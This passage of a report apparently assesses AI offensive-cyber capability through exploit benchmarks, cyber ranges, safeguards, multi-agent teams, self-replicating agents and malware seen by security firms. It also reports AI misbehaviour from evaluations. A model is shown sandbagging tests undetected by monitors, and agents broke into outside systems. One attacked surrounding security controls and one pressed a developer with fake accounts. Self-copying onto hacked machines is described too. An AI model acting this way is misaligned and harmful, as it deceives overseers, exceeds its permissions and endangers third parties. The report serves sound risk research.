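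A third benchmark, ExploitGym, gives the model a known flaw and an input that triggers it, and the model has to turn these into a working attack. There is no partial credit. *ExploitGym* reports that Mythos Preview produced working exploits for 157 flaws and GPT-5.5 for 120, and that models still had some success with widely used defences switched on. According to noze, OpenAI later ran Astra on an updated version with 869 flaws, where it scored 42.4%. A second AI system checks that each exploit used the intended flaw and not a shortcut.

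Progress between models has been uneven. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 scored far above Claude Opus 4.8 on tasks like exploit development, but only modestly above Mythos Preview, which came out two months earlier. Anthropic then reported that Mythos 5.1 met or exceeded Mythos 5 across the company's internal tests. The large jump in spring 2026 was followed by smaller steps at Anthropic, while OpenAI made a large jump in September.

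### Flaws nobody had published

Mercer and Watson asked about unknown vulnerabilities, and the best tests of a model's ability to find them use current products with no planted flaw. No answer can leak, because nobody knows whether a flaw exists. But a failure is hard to interpret, because the model may have missed a flaw or there may have been none to find.

Models have quickly become better at tasks involving security flaws. *ZeroDayBench* tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 on finding and patching 22 new critical flaws, and found that they could not yet do so by themselves. Those models are now about a year old. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, gave Astra 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra found several new flaws (zero-days) in widely used software and in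 mobile devices, but not all 86 solutions involved a new flaw, because some challenges needed a known flaw in a realistic set-up.

Irregular grouped the challenges by predicted difficulty. Astra solved 63% of the easy ones, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14%, 15% and 17%. Both models did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so human predictions of difficulty seem to be a poor guide to how difficult a challenge is for AI. Forecasters who expect models to succeed against easy targets before hard ones could therefore be surprised by which targets models break first. Neither model solved any of the seven "Elite" challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, meaning one with all its normal protections in place. In one case Astra took control of a browser component, but Irregular had switched off the sandbox, a barrier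 that keeps such an attack from reaching the rest of the computer.

OpenAI's own experts got a stronger result. They asked Astra to attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. They gave it the source code and ordinary research tools, and let no one suggest ideas. Astra produced a working attack on the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the public version's protections. Astra adapted the attack to the public version in another 12 hours. It broke the operating system's protections within 12 hours.

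The two accounts don't necessarily conflict. Irregular and OpenAI may have given the model different amounts of time and computing power, or may define "hardened" differently. OpenAI also let Astra delegate work to dozens of subordinate agents, so this wasn't strictly a test of a single agent. OpenAI chose its two targets, whereas Irregular reports a success rate over a large set. OpenAI's result shows that Astra can sometimes break well-protected software, though Irregular's suggests that it usually can't.

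### Whole simulated networks

After breaking one program, an attacker usually has to move from machine to machine. A cyber range is an isolated practice network for testing the whole sequence. AISI's range The Last Ones has about 20 machines and requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in April 2026. A later version of the model completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

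AISI built a route through both of those networks for the model to find. It left such a route out of its next range, Zero Energy, which simulates the office network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both models in the title solved the range in every completed run, and GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details:

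| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The headline figures of five hours and $50 come from the single best run. AISI took five months to build the range, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out, but some reports gave this as the time people took to do what AI did in five hours. There is no human attacker's time to compare with the AI's.

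Twelve successes in twelve runs are good evidence that the model is reliable on this network. If its true success rate were below about 78%, it would succeed in all twelve runs less than 5% of the time. But all twelve runs attacked the same network, so the sample size is one for estimating how often the model would succeed against a different company.

AISI also set up the range incorrectly, which gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than it had intended. The models had no passwords, but AISI says they effectively began as an attacker who already had a foothold. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether they can break in from outside. This may not matter much in practice, because attackers often get a foothold by tricking an employee or using stolen passwords, and neither requires an advanced model. AISI plans to test starting from outside and starting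 with a foothold separately.

A more serious limit is that the test had no active defenders. Zero Energy had automatic security controls but no team watching for intruders and responding to them. Thesis9 reports that AISI therefore thinks the test can't show whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or do real damage on a live network. AISI also says the models carried out original research by forming hypotheses, running experiments and building their own tools. That is impressive, but a model that needs 15 hours of trial and error may be much less dangerous to a company that looks at its alerts.

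AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling". This is true of what the models can do in the range, since more time or better supporting software could only raise the score. The results may not be a floor for success against real companies, whose networks may be larger and have more ways in but may also have people defending them. No published result shows how those differences balance out.

AISI allowed earlier models up to 100 million tokens per run on its ranges, 40 times the limit in its time-horizon tests. Such a run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models. Criminals who hope for a ransom can afford that, or even $168, so the generous budgets are a weaker objection than they first appear.

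### Which costs AI lowers

A high score matters most if it concerns a part of the attack that used to require substantial resources. Researchers at Google DeepMind built an evaluation framework around this idea in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (March 2025). They divided attacks into stages, from gathering information about the target to controlling the compromised machines. They also identified seven typical attack patterns from more than 12,000 real cases in which AI played some part. For each pattern, they looked for bottlenecks, the stages that demand the most skill, time or money, and asked where AI might reduce those demands.

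Bottlenecks limit how much AI can lower the cost of an attack. If a stage accounts for a share s of the cost, and AI makes that stage k times cheaper, the total cost falls to 1 − s + s/k times its original value. Making a stage ten times cheaper cuts the total by only 9% if the stage was a tenth of the cost, but by 54% if it was six tenths. In both cases, the other stages then make up most of the remaining cost, so making the first stage even cheaper saves little more.

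How much money a model that finds exploits for unknown flaws would save depends on the attacker. These exploits can sell for millions of dollars, so the model could greatly reduce spending for a group that buys them, but it would save almost nothing for a group that logs in with stolen passwords.

Comparing two OpenAI models released about two months apart gives a rough idea of which stages are getting easier:

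| Skill | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Tester |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breaking out of isolation software | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 | OpenAI |
| Finding and exploiting flaws, short tasks | 85% | 100% | Irregular |
| Attacking a simulated network, short tasks | 94% | 100% | Irregular |
| Long operations with several stages | 27% | 59% | Irregular |
| Evading defences, short tasks | 51% | 52% | Irregular |

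Astra improved at almost everything except evasion. Irregular used only 22 short tasks across all three skills, so the evasion score depends on a handful of them and could easily change with a different selection. But Mercer and Watson's second obstacle concerns evasion, since malware has to stay hidden as well as work, and a range without defenders can't measure it. If evasion really is improving more slowly, it would become the main limit on attacks against well-defended organisations, and the large gains in exploitation would help those attacks less than one would expect from the scores.

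Evasion may also be harder to train than attack, because a model usually gets immediate feedback on whether its attack on a program worked but may get none when somebody detects it. This is speculative, and a developer or attacker could change it by including realistic defenders in the training.

### Tests of malicious code itself

Most of these tests concern breaking into systems. Few published tests examine whether a model can write malware, which is the first candidate inflection point. Netskope's *The Future of Malware is LLM-powered* describes a partial exception. After persuading GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to produce malicious code, the researchers tested whether a model could write a working script that detects a virtual machine, a simulated computer that security analysts use to study malware safely.

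Netskope found GPT-4's scripts too unreliable to use and concluded that malware that depends on a model for its code was possible in principle but not yet practical. GPT-5 did better in early tests, producing working code in 18 of 20 runs in one environment. However, its safeguards changed the code so that it no longer did what the researchers had asked for.

The 18 of 20 result is therefore hard to interpret. It shows that GPT-5 wrote code that ran reliably, but not that it could write working harmful code. GPT-5 may have been able to write the missing harmful function but declined, or the function may have been harder to get right, and the test can't distinguish between the two. Given how well later models program, the first explanation is more likely.

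Even a complete success would have covered a small part of the problem, because one short script is much less than a program that spreads, stays hidden and keeps in touch with its operator for weeks. Netskope's test also concerned malware that consults a model while running, so each piece of code has to work without a person checking it. Unreliable code is much less of a problem for an attacker who uses a model to write malware in advance, because they can test the result and ask for corrections. The exploit and programming results make it very likely that current models could help such an attacker a great deal, but this is an inference from related skills, since the published tests don't measure it directly.

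### Safeguards

AISI tested the Astra models without the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use, and most of the highest scores come from similar conditions. Testing without safeguards is the right way to measure capability, because otherwise the evaluator would be measuring the model's willingness to help. However, the results don't show what an ordinary customer can do.

Safeguards can greatly reduce the help with cyberattacks that public users get from a model. According to Anthropic, when Fable 5 detects a request about cyberattacks, it hands the request to the older Opus 4.8, so it performs about as well as that model on cyber tests. The current versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, but Anthropic limits access to Mythos to organisations it has vetted. When OpenAI tested its safeguards with requests written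 to get around them, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker could keep trying until a request got through, although OpenAI also monitors accounts and can block them.

Safeguards of this kind don't work on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. In July 2026 AISI estimated that the best open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones on its cyber tests, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The estimate has held up since. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot matched Mythos 5 on three new ranges. Moonshot published the model's weights in November, five months after Mythos 5 came out. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range.

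So a test without safeguards is also a rough forecast of what people will be able to run without them. If open models stay four to seven months behind, one as capable as GPT-6 Astra would arrive between January and April 2027. This estimate extrapolates from a few models, and Astra was an unusually large step, so an open equivalent may well take longer.

### Models that recognise a test

Some models can tell when somebody is testing them. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises OpenAI's own account, in which GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra. A model that recognises a capability test might deliberately do badly, and OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, when researchers pushed it to, could do this without its monitors noticing. A low score is therefore weaker evidence of what a model can do than it used to be. This problem doesn't affect high scores, because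 a model can't pretend to have broken into a network.

Tests of how a model behaves are more vulnerable to the model recognising that it is being tested. During one earlier cyber evaluation, agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company unrelated to the task. OpenAI then built a test in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its assigned problem. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the simulations and Astra in none. Astra's score could mean either that it is better behaved or that it recognised the test.

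In a test by AISI, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to accept malicious code. Newer Claude models behaved better in testing. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement reflects better training or the models' awareness that they were being evaluated.

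## Experiments with several AI agents working together

It can be hard to say whether a system is one agent or several. When OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra attack a browser, the model could delegate parts of the work to dozens of subordinate agents, and the result still counted as Astra's. CREST's list of candidate inflection points includes AI systems that cooperate in malicious teams, but it doesn't define a team, and the phrase could mean at least three things.

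### What a malicious team could be

In most experiments, one person or group runs many agents and gives them all the same goal, so the team is effectively a single attacker that can do more work.

A malicious team could also consist of colluding agents with different owners. *From Thinker to Society* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent security, lists collusion among the risks that arise when agents from different organisations communicate. It also lists harmful instructions that spread from agent to agent and failures that cascade through connected systems. An attacker could cause some of these problems by corrupting a single agent, and testing agents one at a time would miss them. The survey classifies these threats but does not measure how common they are.

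Finally, people can work alongside agents, as in the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025, where people made a few of the decisions. Such collaboration is hard to study in a laboratory because the result depends on the people as well as the model.

If an AI company spots a team of agents run by one operator, it can close that operator's accounts, but this does little against colluding agents with separate owners. Nearly all the experimental evidence concerns teams with one operator.

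### Why more agents might help

The simplest advantage of using several agents is that they can search in parallel. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of K independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. Ten agents that each have a 10% chance will therefore succeed about 65% of the time. But one agent that makes ten independent attempts has the same chance, so the team is faster without being more capable.

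Dividing a task among several agents could also help, because each agent can keep track of one part. A model can only take in a limited amount of text at once, and the record of a long task can fill that space. Agents can also check each other's work, which helps if they don't all make the same mistakes.

The main disadvantage is cost. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, calculates how many attempts by a single agent one could buy for the price of a debate between agents. If K agents debate for T rounds, and each reads the others' latest answers, the price is

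KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

single attempts, where r is the answer's share of the text in one attempt. If r is a half, two rounds with five agents cost as much as 20 single attempts, and two rounds with ten agents cost as much as 65. Doubling the team more than triples the cost, because every agent has to read what all the others wrote.

Discussion can also make answers worse, and the same process that helps weak agents can harm strong ones. Suppose that in each round a wrong agent switches to the right answer with probability a, and a right agent switches to a wrong one with probability b. Accuracy then falls whenever it starts above a/(a + b). If a is 30% and b is 10%, that threshold is 75%. Agents that start out right 60% of the time improve to 66% after one round, while agents that start at 90% drop to 84%. This model is crude, since a and b don't depend on how many of the other agents are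 right.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also proves that if all the agents have read the same material, their messages can't add any information about the answer. Talking may still help because it makes the agents think for longer, but a single agent can think for longer too. Teams have more to gain when each agent sees something that the others don't. That could be the case in a large computer network, so results from quiz questions may not carry over to intrusions.

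### The 2024 experiment

*Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known experiment on attacking teams. It comes from the same research group as the one-day study by Fang and colleagues. The researchers tested a team of GPT-4 agents on 14 real flaws in web software, reproduced in an isolated environment. The team exploited 42% of the flaws within five attempts, 2.0 times the rate of one GPT-4 agent working alone, and succeeded in 18% of single attempts, 4.3 times the lone agent's rate. Neither the two vulnerability scanners tested nor the teams built on open models exploited any of the flaws.

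The title is a little misleading, because all 14 flaws were already public and the software's makers knew about them. The researchers kept the agents from knowing about them by withholding the descriptions and choosing flaws published after GPT-4's training data ended.

The team's advantage is also less clear than the multiples suggest. They imply that the single agent exploited about 21% of the flaws within five attempts, slightly more than the team's 18% with one. In a run that Zhu and colleagues describe, the team sent agents to the same website at least seven times, which still counted as one attempt. Much of the gain may therefore have come from trying more often. The sample was also only 14 flaws, so the team's 42% is about six flaws and the single agent's 21% is about three, a difference that could easily be chance.

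Some of the gain came from reference documents that the team's members could read, rather than from the number of agents. When the researchers removed these documents, success per attempt fell by a factor of 2.1. That was still about twice the single agent's rate, but it is much weaker evidence for teamwork than the figure of 4.3 suggests.

### Comparisons on equal budgets

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested 260 combinations of model, team design and task, and tried to give teams and single agents the same tools, instructions and computing budget. Team results ranged from 80.8% better than a single agent's in financial analysis to 70.0% worse in a planning game. These are relative changes, so an 80.8% improvement would raise a score of 40% to about 72%. Financial analysis splits easily into separate parts, whereas each step in the planning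 game depends on the ones before it.

In a cyberattack, several agents can divide up the search for flaws in many programs, but moving through a network often has to be done in sequence. None of the six benchmarks that Kim and colleagues used was mainly a security test, so their figures can't be used to determine whether the divisible or the sequential work matters more.

Kim and colleagues also offer a rule of thumb: additional agents tend to stop helping once a single agent can solve about 45% of the tasks. If the rule holds, teams would become less useful as models improve, and cooperation would be an odd candidate for an inflection point. The rule is shaky, though. The statistical effect behind it doesn't survive a stricter correction, as Yang and Shi (2026) point out in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*

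Yang and Shi tested the rule on simulated customer-service conversations, comparing a team of agents with a single agent. They registered their plan in advance and limited how much text each system could write. The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of 13 valid comparisons and tied in the other. In the main analysis, it scored 28 percentage points lower on average. In the two comparisons where the rule predicted that a team would help, the team scored 13 and 22 points lower.

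Yang and Shi's team of agents was seriously handicapped because the planning agent couldn't see the descriptions of the tools that another agent would use, and about three quarters of its orders to change something didn't go through exactly as written. Yang and Shi had prepared a fix but didn't run the full test with it, so the result may apply more to this team than to teams in general. But the tight budget wasn't the only problem, because without the limit the team at best matched the single agent, while using 5.5 times as much text.

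Another weakness in much of the older evidence for teams is that it compares a whole team with one attempt by one agent. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined nine studies and found 123 comparisons in which a team beat a single attempt. In 53 of them, the team's lead disappeared when the single agent could make several attempts. In one of the studies, for example, average accuracy across 14 pairings of a model with a benchmark was 67.0% for a single attempt, 71.5% for a debate among five agents, and 74.7% for a majority vote of five separate answers without debate.

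The team still did better in the other 70 comparisons, though it may have had the larger budget in some of them. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) fixed the amount of text the models could use for thinking. Single agents consistently matched or beat teams on questions that require linking several facts.

*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) also reports that, in web development tasks, larger teams of agents used more text in total. The text used per agent was lowest at around eight agents and rose in larger teams.

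### Teams in security tests

*Towards Optimal Agentic Architectures for Offensive Security Tasks* (David and Gervais, 2026) reports the most relevant comparison. David and Gervais gave a single agent and four kinds of team the same tools, limits per run and 20 deliberately flawed programs. They ran each design 120 times and counted a run as a success only if the system identified the flaw correctly and an automatic check confirmed it.

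| Design | Confirmed flaws | Cost per confirmed flaw |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One agent | 50.8% | $0.058 |
| Three agents working separately | 64.2% | $0.143 |
| Three agents that vote | 45.8% | $0.212 |
| Team under a central planner | 36.7% | $0.115 |
| Mixed design with two branches | 51.7% | $0.155 |

The three agents in the best "team" never communicate. They work on the same program, and the best of their three results counts. The costs in the table imply that a run with three agents cost about three times as much as a run with one, even though the limits were equal. An attacker could get the same benefit by running the single agent three times.

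Even that benefit was smaller than expected. If a single agent succeeds 50.8% of the time, at least one of three independent attempts should succeed about 88% of the time. The actual figure was 64.2%, probably because agents that share a model tend to fail on the same programs. If so, adding more copies of the same model would soon bring diminishing returns.

The poor result for central planning is hard to interpret because that team tested only its planner's first guess, while the single agent could work through a list of possibilities. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of having a leader with the effect of having fewer tries. Kim and colleagues, by contrast, had found that errors grew 17.2-fold when agents worked separately and only 4.4-fold when a coordinator checked the work. The two findings are compatible because an automatic check in David and Gervais's test rejected false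 claims, so separate agents could not spread them.

The programs were also only 15 to 44 lines long, and each contained one main flaw. That left very little work to divide, so the test can't show whether a team would do better on a large target. The models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4 and Kimi K2) are also well behind current ones.

Larger tests seldom isolate the effect of teamwork. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) cites a multi-agent system called ARTEMIS that outperformed nine of ten human testers on a university network with 8,000 machines. This result compares a team of agents with people, and a single agent might have done as well.

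Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues added AI defenders, which AISI's ranges lack, to practice networks. Attacking agents achieved 41% to 100% of their objectives on undefended networks and 0% to 55% on networks defended by AI agents. In one military exercise, a team of attacking agents took over all 16 machines when there were no defenders and none when there were. On a simulated company network, however, a smaller defending model detected the attack early but still lost 11 of 13 machines, the same number as with no defence.

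Two of the organisations behind the study sell security AI and practice networks, so they have an interest in the result. Still, the study suggests that an attacking team's success against an undefended network does not reliably predict its success against a defended one.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

Most of these experiments used fewer than a dozen agents, but lawful teams have become far larger. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that in September 2026, 10,000 agents directed by OpenAI's mathematicians solved the Navier–Stokes problem by proving that the equations for fluid flow can "blow up". Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the work cost "millions of dollars" and that the model was significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra.

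According to OpenAI's account, which the software developer Willison quotes, the agents took about 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, sending 2.7 million messages and producing around 130 billion tokens of text. That is roughly 48,000 tokens per message, so the agents seem to have done a lot of work between messages. At Astra's public prices, which Willison uses to estimate the cost of the whole project, including attempts at other problems, the Navier–Stokes part would have cost about $6.5 million. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's hardest network cost $168, nearly 40,000 times less.

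The proof shows that a company can run thousands of agents on one problem and get a worthwhile result. It doesn't show that the result required multiple agents, because nobody has published a comparison with a single agent using the same model and budget. Few attackers could spend millions of dollars on a single problem, although some states could.

Mathematics also suits large teams unusually well, because ten thousand agents can fail at a proof without consequences. If that many agents tried to break into one company's network, they would be easy to notice. Searching a program for flaws is closer to mathematics in this respect, because agents can do it in private. If very large teams do change the threat sharply, they are more likely to do so by finding flaws than by carrying out intrusions.

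### Agents that copy themselves

In most teams, the operator or a lead agent decides how many agents to run. Agents that can copy themselves could increase their own number. Two studies in 2026 tested whether current models can copy themselves onto computers they first have to break into.

Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, ran their main tests on isolated machines. Each target had one easy flaw and no other defences. An attempt succeeded if it ended with a working copy of a model on the target. Open models' success rates ranged from 0% to 33%. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 81% of the time and GPT-5.4 33%, but both copied an open model because they have no access to their own files.

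These rates exclude runs in which the model refused. This makes sense for measuring capability, but it makes a large difference for GPT-5.4, which refused 46 of 82 times. Across all runs, GPT-5.4 succeeded 15% of the time and Opus 4.6 succeeded 73% of the time. The researchers told the models to copy themselves, so the results don't show whether a model would try to do so without being told.

Further copying was much less reliable. With one of the open models, the first copy succeeded 19% of the time, the next 9% and the one after that 6%. If these rates multiply, a single attempt has about a one in a thousand chance of producing three copies in a row. Air and colleagues also describe one run in which another open model made three successive copies without help, in 2 hours and 41 minutes, on machines the researchers had prepared. A single run isn't enough to estimate a success rate.

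The success rate rose from 6% for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, to 16% for Opus 4.5 in November and 81% for Opus 4.6 the following February. Steady improvement on every step can produce such a jump on a task with many steps, but it probably isn't the whole explanation. If all eight of the stages that Air and colleagues tracked were equally hard, the error rate per stage would have had to fall from about 20% to 3% in the three months between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. They found that the models generally broke into the target at high rates and differed much more in the stages that followed, so a few difficult stages may have held the older models back.

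In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tested a self-copying program on an isolated network of 33 machines, after giving every machine common, known weaknesses. Over 15 seven-day runs, the program copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines, or 61.8% of the network. The researchers gave it no means of concealment. They also withheld many details from publication, which was sensible but makes the result harder for others to check.

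Twenty machines in a week is slow compared with WannaCry, a worm that encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days in 2017. But a test on 33 machines can't show how the program would behave on a larger network, how many real machines have weaknesses like the planted ones, or how soon a security team would notice the activity.

Self-copying has a threshold like that of an infectious disease. If each copy produces 0.9 further copies on average, the program dies out after about ten copies in total. If each produces 1.1, the number can keep growing until the program runs out of machines it can enter. A small improvement in either capability or defences could therefore have a very large effect. In Guan and colleagues' network the average must have been above one at first, but neither study provides a good estimate for real networks.

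### Teams that act less safely than their members

A team of AI agents can also cause unintended harm, as agents did in 2026 when they broke into outside systems during evaluations. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) investigates why a team may act less safely than one agent running on the same model.

In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient below $1,000. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers.

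With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's program caught sepsis cases at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 but about one point for Sonnet 4.6, a weaker model. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17 points. How a model behaves alone or in one team is therefore a poor guide to how it will behave in another team.

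Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists use to explain why bystanders fail to help in an emergency when others are present. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, notice that it was harming patients, or fix it once they noticed. In a statistical analysis of the sepsis task, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the difference between single agents and teams.

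That figure should be treated with some caution, because whether an agent tried to fix the problem is so close to the final result that the two would be expected to be related. Another AI model judged the agents' behaviour from records of their work, and it had access to the outcome of each run. The researchers required it to support its judgements with quotations, but the outcome could still have influenced those judgements. In the news task, the same behaviours explained the gap much less clearly.

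Changing how the team worked provided stronger evidence. Group chats and reviews by other agents didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of the whole system's safety and have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing the work. This brought the sepsis teams back to roughly the level of a single agent, but closed only part of the gap for one model in the news task. The study covered only Claude models, so other companies' models may behave differently.

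None of the tasks involved a cyberattack, and a malicious operator wouldn't appoint a safety lead. The experiments are still relevant to malicious teams because AI companies mostly train and test their models' safe behaviour one agent at a time. An agent that would notice the harm in a whole task may not notice it or act on it when it sees only one part. Srinivasan and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, which found that people can misuse two individually safe models together for tasks that neither could reliably do alone. A company that tests only its own model could not discover this.

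## Malware samples collected by security companies

Security companies collect and analyze malicious files to find out what attackers have made with AI, while laboratory tests measure what it could do for them. The companies usually count these samples by hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents. Changing a single character in a file changes its hash, so one program can account for many samples.

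### Where samples come from

Many samples come from VirusTotal, a Google-owned website where anyone can upload a file and have dozens of antivirus products scan it. Victims and security teams use it to check suspicious files. Researchers also upload their own prototypes, and some malware authors seem to upload unfinished work to see whether antivirus products recognise it, so a file on VirusTotal may never have had a victim.

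Companies also run suspicious files in sandboxes, isolated computers that record what a file does. The recording shows behaviour that analysts might miss in the code, but it does not show whether the file came from an attack or from a company testing its own defences.

The best evidence of an attack is a malicious file on somebody's computer. A security company collects data, known as telemetry, from the computers its products protect, and can search it for the hash of a known file. The search covers only that company's customers and finds only exact copies of the file.

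### Signs that AI wrote a program

Language models write code in a fairly recognisable style. In *What AI-generated malware looks like under the microscope*, Zorz (2026) interviewed Lindsay Kaye, who leads threat intelligence at HUMAN Security. Kaye looks for emojis, log messages with good spelling and grammar, and comments that describe every function in the same format. Malware authors rarely write such comments. However, Kaye warns that not every program with these features is AI-generated.

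The security company Huntress found similar signs in a script from a real intrusion in June 2026, according to SC Media's *Threat actor uses AI-generated malware in network intrusion* (2026). The script's title included the phrases "100% Working" and "FULLY FIXED", and it printed its results in more colours than it needed. Huntress also counted a placeholder server name as a sign of AI. Kaye treats placeholder names as a sign that the author didn't write the code. The author could equally have copied an example from the internet, as malware authors did long before language models.

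Some malware contains stronger signs that AI helped write it. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes CANFAIL, malware used against Ukrainian organisations, in which comments point out that certain blocks of code do nothing. A person who adds filler to hide malicious code has little reason to label it. Google also found an invented severity score in a criminal group's exploit for a zero-day flaw. Google has "high confidence" that AI helped both to find the flaw and to write the exploit. The invented score is good evidence that AI helped write the exploit, but little evidence that it helped find the flaw. Google bases the latter claim partly on the type of flaw, a mistake in the program's logic that language models are good at spotting.

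Comments in code can suggest that AI wrote it, but compiling a program into the form a computer runs removes them, and a careful author can delete them first. Analysts are therefore most likely to recognise AI in uncompiled scripts by careless authors, which probably makes AI-written malware look cruder than it is.

These errors also make it hard to estimate how much malware AI writes. Suppose AI wrote a share p of all programs, and analysts recognise a fraction d of those but wrongly flag a fraction f of the rest. They will then report a share of

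s = pd + (1 − p)f.

If security companies report that 10% of malware samples are AI-written, and they mislabel 5% of human-written samples as AI-written, the true share depends on how many AI-written samples they recognise. It is 20% if they recognise 30% of them, and 50% if they recognise 15%. Measuring the recognition and mislabelling rates would require a large set of malware whose authorship is known.

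Security companies usually learn by accident that AI wrote a malware sample, as happened with VoidLink, a toolkit for controlling hacked Linux computers. According to Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026), its analysts first took the malware for the work of a well-resourced team. Then they found planning files that the developer had left exposed on a server. The files set out some 30 weeks of work for three teams, but the malware was running about a week after the project began, and by then had more than 88,000 lines of code. Check Point concluded that AI had written nearly all of it, probably under one person's direction. Elastic's *Illuminating VoidLink*, based on source code that Elastic obtained separately, calls Check Point's evidence compelling.

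Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) says AI's role in VoidLink was invisible until the leak, but Cisco's *Shields up* (2026) says the code contained several signs that a language model had helped. The two companies may have examined different material, since source code preserves much that a compiled program loses.

VoidLink is the strongest public evidence for the first candidate inflection point, AI that writes sophisticated malware by itself. It falls slightly short of that point because an expert developer gave the AI a design and some existing code, then directed and reviewed the work. Check Point names no victims in its account of VoidLink's development.

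### Signs that malware consults a model

AI-enabled malware is easier to recognise than AI-written malware because it has to contain instructions for the model. It often also contains a key, a code that gives access to a company's AI service. SentinelOne's *LABScon25 Replay* describes a search of a year of VirusTotal files that found more than 7,000 samples containing over 6,000 different keys. Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer* reports that most of these samples were harmless programs that had leaked a key. Counting every sample with a key would therefore have greatly overstated the amount of AI-enabled malware.

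When the researchers also searched for instructions to a model, they found MalTerminal, which uses GPT-4 to write ransomware or code for remote control. It may be the earliest known AI-enabled malware. The Hacker News (2025) reports that there is no evidence anyone deployed it, and that it could be a demonstration or a tool for authorised testing.

Even a malicious file that appears to contact a language model may not do so. Akamai, another security company, investigated one such file and found that its requests didn't have the form a language model service requires. Some malware contains a real AI feature that doesn't work. Securitricks' *Analyzing the Current State of AI Use in Malware* (2026) summarises an investigation of a data-stealing program with GPT-3.5 built in. The investigators called the program "AI theater" because the GPT-3.5 feature did nothing.

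Cisco's research group, Talos, has tried to make these judgements more systematic. *Introducing CAIRN* (Fetterman, 2026) presents a toolkit for finding and classifying malware that uses AI, and *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (Markovic, 2026) explains the toolkit's three levels of evidence. A file reaches the lowest level if it contains any AI-related text, and the middle level if a combination of traces suggests that the AI feature works. Talos reserves the highest level for confirmed malware families. CAIRN examines data about files without running them, so even a file at the middle level may have an AI feature that is only for show.

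### Unit 42's 405 samples

*The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), from Palo Alto Networks' research arm, Unit 42, provides the most detailed count. It covers 405 samples from the security company's own sandbox service, VirusTotal and published research. The count includes any malware in which AI played a part in the program, its delivery or its branding, such as a program that secretly mined cryptocurrency and had a filename mentioning ChatGPT.

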